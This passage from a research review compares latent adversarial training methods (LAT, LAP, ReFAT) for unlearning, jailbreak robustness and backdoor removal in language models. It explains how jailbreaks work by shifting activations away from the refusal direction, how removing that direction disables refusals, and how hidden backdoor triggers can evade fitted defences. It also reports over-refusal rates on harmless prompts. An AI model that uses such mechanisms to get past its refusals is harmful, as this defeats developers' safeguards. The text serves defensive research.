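The constraint limits the Mahalanobis length of δ to ε. With standard deviations of 10 and 0.5 and ε = 0.6, the search may move up to 6 in the wide direction and 0.3 in the narrow one. The researchers hoped the search would then work with coherent features of the books.

The table compares this with their main experiment. Each entry gives two values, the first for training without LAT and the second for training with it. The middle and last columns show how much the models' continuations reveal about the books, so lower is better.

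| Bound on the perturbation | MMLU | Familiarity, with a summary in the prompt | Familiarity, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 norm | 45.6% → 43.9% | 0.116 → 0.039 | 0.038 → 0.012 |
| Whitened | 43.2% → 44.0% | 0.130 → 0.119 | 0.043 → 0.035 |

With the whitened bound, LAT no longer lowered MMLU, but it reduced the familiarity scores by only 8% and 19%, compared with about two-thirds under the plain bound. Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as weaker unlearning with less of a trade-off in general capability. That is right relative to training without LAT, but the two LAT models have almost the same absolute MMLU score, and the one with the whitened bound retains about three times as much of the material it was trained to forget.

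Two things prevent a firm conclusion about over-conservatism. First, the whitened runs also used low-rank adapters, which train a small addition to each weight matrix and leave the matrix itself fixed. This may be why those runs start from a lower MMLU score. Second, the whitened perturbations may have been weaker, and a smaller L2 ball could also have removed both the harm and most of the benefit. To separate the effect of whitening from that of weaker perturbations, researchers would have to set the whitened and L2 bounds so that the search raises the loss equally under both, and then compare the models.

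### Perturbations that stand in for a paraphrase

Other methods define a realistic state by its effect on the model. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, aimed to make models answer well however a user phrases a question. They measured activations halfway through a 40-layer Llama-2 model for 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. The paraphrase that produced the worst answer tended to be further from the original question than paraphrases were from one another. Although this distance correlated only modestly with the drop in quality (a rank correlation of 0.36), the result suggested training on states that are far from the original but keep its meaning.

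Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), therefore turns LAT's search around. LAT limits the size of δ and maximizes the loss. LAP maximizes the size and limits the change in the loss:

maximize ‖δ‖, subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

J(δ) is the loss on the desired answer when the perturbation is present. ε is now a limit on loss, with values such as 0.01 or 0.10. A weight on the constraint rises while the search violates it and falls otherwise. The weight update is the same as in untargeted LAT.

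Fu and Barez scored models by how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4's. Averaged over paraphrases, this rate was 15.5% with LAP and 15.0% with LAT for Llama-3-8B, and 14.1% and 12.1% for a Mistral model. Removing the limit on the loss lowered Llama-3's average from 17.9% to 16.7%, and its average for the worst paraphrase from 5.0% to 1.6%. These results are encouraging for the constraint, but the full method scored 17.9% in the second comparison and 15.5% in the first, on the same model and benchmark, so differences of a point or two may not be reliable.

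Over six standard capability tests, the Llama-3 model averaged 57.0% after LAT, 60.4% after LAP and 59.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Almost all of LAT's deficit relative to ordinary fine-tuning comes from one test, the easy half of a set of school science questions, where the model scored 62.8% after LAT and 80.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the other five tests together, the two methods are level. LAT hardly changed the score on the hard half of the same question set, so the drop looks more like an anomaly in one evaluation than a general loss of capability.

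LAP's constraint also doesn't ensure that a state is reachable. If a direction has no effect on later layers, the search can move any distance along it without changing the loss, and the objective rewards larger moves. Fu and Barez found that the perturbation kept growing during the search whether the limit on the loss was tight or loose, which fits this explanation. The method may therefore favour large, harmless departures from real activations.

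The constraint is unsuitable for hidden triggers in any case. A trigger works by making the safe answer improbable. If the probability of a refusal falls from 99% to 1%, its loss rises by about 4.6, or 0.23 per token for a refusal of 20 tokens. This exceeds even the loosest limit Fu and Barez report, so LAP would rule out the failure the developer is looking for. Fu and Barez designed LAP for consistency between paraphrases, where a large rise in the loss suggests that the meaning has changed.

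### One direction that real attacks use

A developer can also perturb activations only along a direction that text is known to move them. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called ReFAT that restricts the perturbation to the refusal direction, which is the same kind of average difference that Abbas and colleagues used.

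The researchers first checked that real jailbreaks act along the refusal direction. For four kinds of attack, including optimized suffixes and prompts written by people, they averaged the change in activations between each harmful request and its successful jailbreak. In all three models, these changes pointed away from refusal far more than chance would explain. They then ran the jailbreaks again while resetting the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests. This effectively disabled all the attacks without degrading the models' writing, so the shift away from refusal is a cause of the attacks' success.

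Let r be the refusal direction scaled to length 1. To simulate an attack, Yu and colleagues replace the refusal component of an activation h with m, its average over harmless prompts:

h′ = h − (r·h) r + m r

If harmful prompts average 8 along r and harmless ones average 2, a harmful prompt's component along r is set to 2, and the rest of its activation is unchanged. In early experiments, the researchers set the component to zero instead, and the models' performance deteriorated considerably. They suggest that zero lay outside the normal range. During training, though, they leave out m to save time, and report that including it made little difference.

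ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests with the direction removed part of the time, along with ordinary training on harmless conversations. Because the weights change during training, the code recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. ReFAT involves no search, and by the researchers' count of passes through the model, it takes about a tenth as much computation as LAT.

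The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and the rest are percentages. The last three columns show attack success for optimized suffixes, requests rewritten by another model, and removal of the refusal direction.

| Training | MT-Bench | MMLU | XSTest compliance | Suffix | Rewritten | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.24 | 65.9 | 97.2 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
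| Refusal training | 6.85 | 65.0 | 96.4 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 6.94 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 6.54 | 63.8 | 98.0 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 6.98 | 65.2 | 97.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

LAT and ReFAT protected about equally well against text attacks. Averaged over direct requests and all four kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against LAT and 7.8% against ReFAT. ReFAT scored 1.4 points higher on MMLU and 0.44 higher on MT-Bench. This matches the over-conservatism hypothesis, which predicts that a more realistic perturbation, such as ReFAT's, will give equal robustness with a smaller loss of capability.

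The comparison is not well controlled, however. Yu and colleagues used the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released instead of training their own, so the two models differ in their training data and settings as well as in the perturbation. ReFAT's gains also can't come from fewer needless refusals, because LAT has the highest XSTest compliance in the table, slightly above the original model's. The test used only 100 prompts, and ReFAT had trained on 150 others from the same benchmark. Even so, LAT's result gives no sign that perturbing hidden layers made this model refuse harmless requests.

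A Mistral model did show such refusals. Its compliance on XSTest was 92.4% originally, 88.4% after either refusal training or ReFAT, 83.6% after training on perturbed embeddings, and 80.0% after R2D2. Perturbing along the refusal direction therefore lowered compliance no further than refusal training alone, while the much less restricted embedding perturbations did lower it further. R2D2 again did worse than embedding perturbations, even though all its training states are reachable. With 100 prompts, the gap between 88.4% and 83.6% is only about five answers.

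Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an optimizer could find. They compared refusal directions with 99 random vectors of the same length, and those from the last few layers were close to the worst. But an optimizer might find a perturbation far more damaging than any random vector. The experiment supports using the refusal direction as an attack that takes little compute, but it doesn't show how much damage is missed by restricting the attack to that direction.

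ReFAT did not stop every jailbreak. Suffixes that made the model answer in Italian or heavy slang could still get harmful instructions from it. The researchers had computed the refusal direction using harmless instructions in a very different style, and they recommend using more varied ones. They did not test ReFAT on planted backdoors. A trigger that makes a model write insecure code may not involve refusal at all, in which case removing the refusal direction would not imitate the trigger's effect.

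### A proposal to require reachable states

The University of Oxford's *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training* describes a master's project that would restrict the search to reachable states, meaning perturbed states that some valid prompt could produce. This is meant to avoid wasting capacity and to let the search go further from known harmful prompts. Current methods have to stay close to those prompts to limit the damage to general capabilities. The description reports no results and doesn't specify the techniques that would "encourage—or even enforce" reachability.

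The injectivity results imply that strictly enforcing the requirement on both the prompt and the answer would force δ to be zero. The project would have to enforce it only at the prompt positions, or replace the whole prompt with another. Either way, the optimizer would have to choose among the activations of actual texts, which brings back the token search that LAT was designed to avoid.

Encouraging near-reachability is more practical. Training could follow the design of Stutz and colleagues, with a generative model of activations as the decoder. The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues is a candidate, but it treats each token position separately, so it can't ensure that activations are consistent across positions. If the generative model fits some part of the data poorly, the benefit could disappear there, as it did for the photographs of clothing.

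### States that the data do not contain

Restricting the region to realistic states helped with synonyms because the developer had written the list of permitted words, so the hull was sure to contain them all. With a hidden trigger, the developer has only activations sampled from text without it. A region fitted closely to that sample can leave out the triggered state, even though that state is reachable.

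For example, suppose two numbers describe an activation. The first is 1 if the request is harmful, and the second is 1 if the refusal signal is on. Ordinary text produces (0, 0) for harmless requests and (1, 1) for harmful ones, while a trigger phrase that switches off refusal produces (1, 0). The box includes this state, but the convex hull of the ordinary activations excludes it because the hull is only the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Covering (1, 0) was unnecessary in the example with the two synonyms, but here it is the only state that the training needs to reach. ReFAT reaches it because it removes the refusal signal from harmful prompts, whether or not ordinary text ever does so.

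Collecting more data helps only slowly. If one text in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 100,000 texts has about a 10% chance of including it. Even if a text with the trigger were sampled, a limit at the 95th percentile of distance, as in *In-Distribution Steering*, would probably exclude it, because such a limit excludes 5% of the sample, or 50,000 times the trigger's share. The trigger would also have little effect on whitening. If it moves the activation by 20 in one text in a million, it adds only about 0.0004 to the variance in that direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.02.

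Giving unlikely states a lower weight, in the spirit of Hubinger's penalty, doesn't avoid the problem if the weights come from the same sample. Suppose activations along the trigger's direction have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model misbehaves when they exceed 4. A fitted Gaussian puts that threshold 40 standard deviations from the mean, where the density is about 10^347 times lower than at the centre. If such activations actually occur once in a million uses, training would ignore a failure that would probably occur among millions of users.

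The earlier linear model suggests that keeping such directions in the region might do little harm, because in that model the damage comes only from directions that harmless prompts use. Whitening, however, allows the largest perturbations along the directions those prompts use most. On this view, a developer should limit the search along the directions that harmless prompts need and leave it freer elsewhere, which is roughly the opposite of fitting the region to the data. The letter-image results are evidence against taking this too far, because the classifiers needed more data when they had to resist perturbations at right angles to every real image.

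Researchers could check part of this without adversarial training. They could take models with planted backdoors, fit each candidate region to activations from text without the trigger, and record how often the triggered activations fall inside it. If a region excludes nearly all of them, training within it could remove the backdoor only through side effects on the states it does cover. If a region includes them but excludes most of the plain ball, a full comparison with LAT on both backdoor removal and needless refusals would be worth running.
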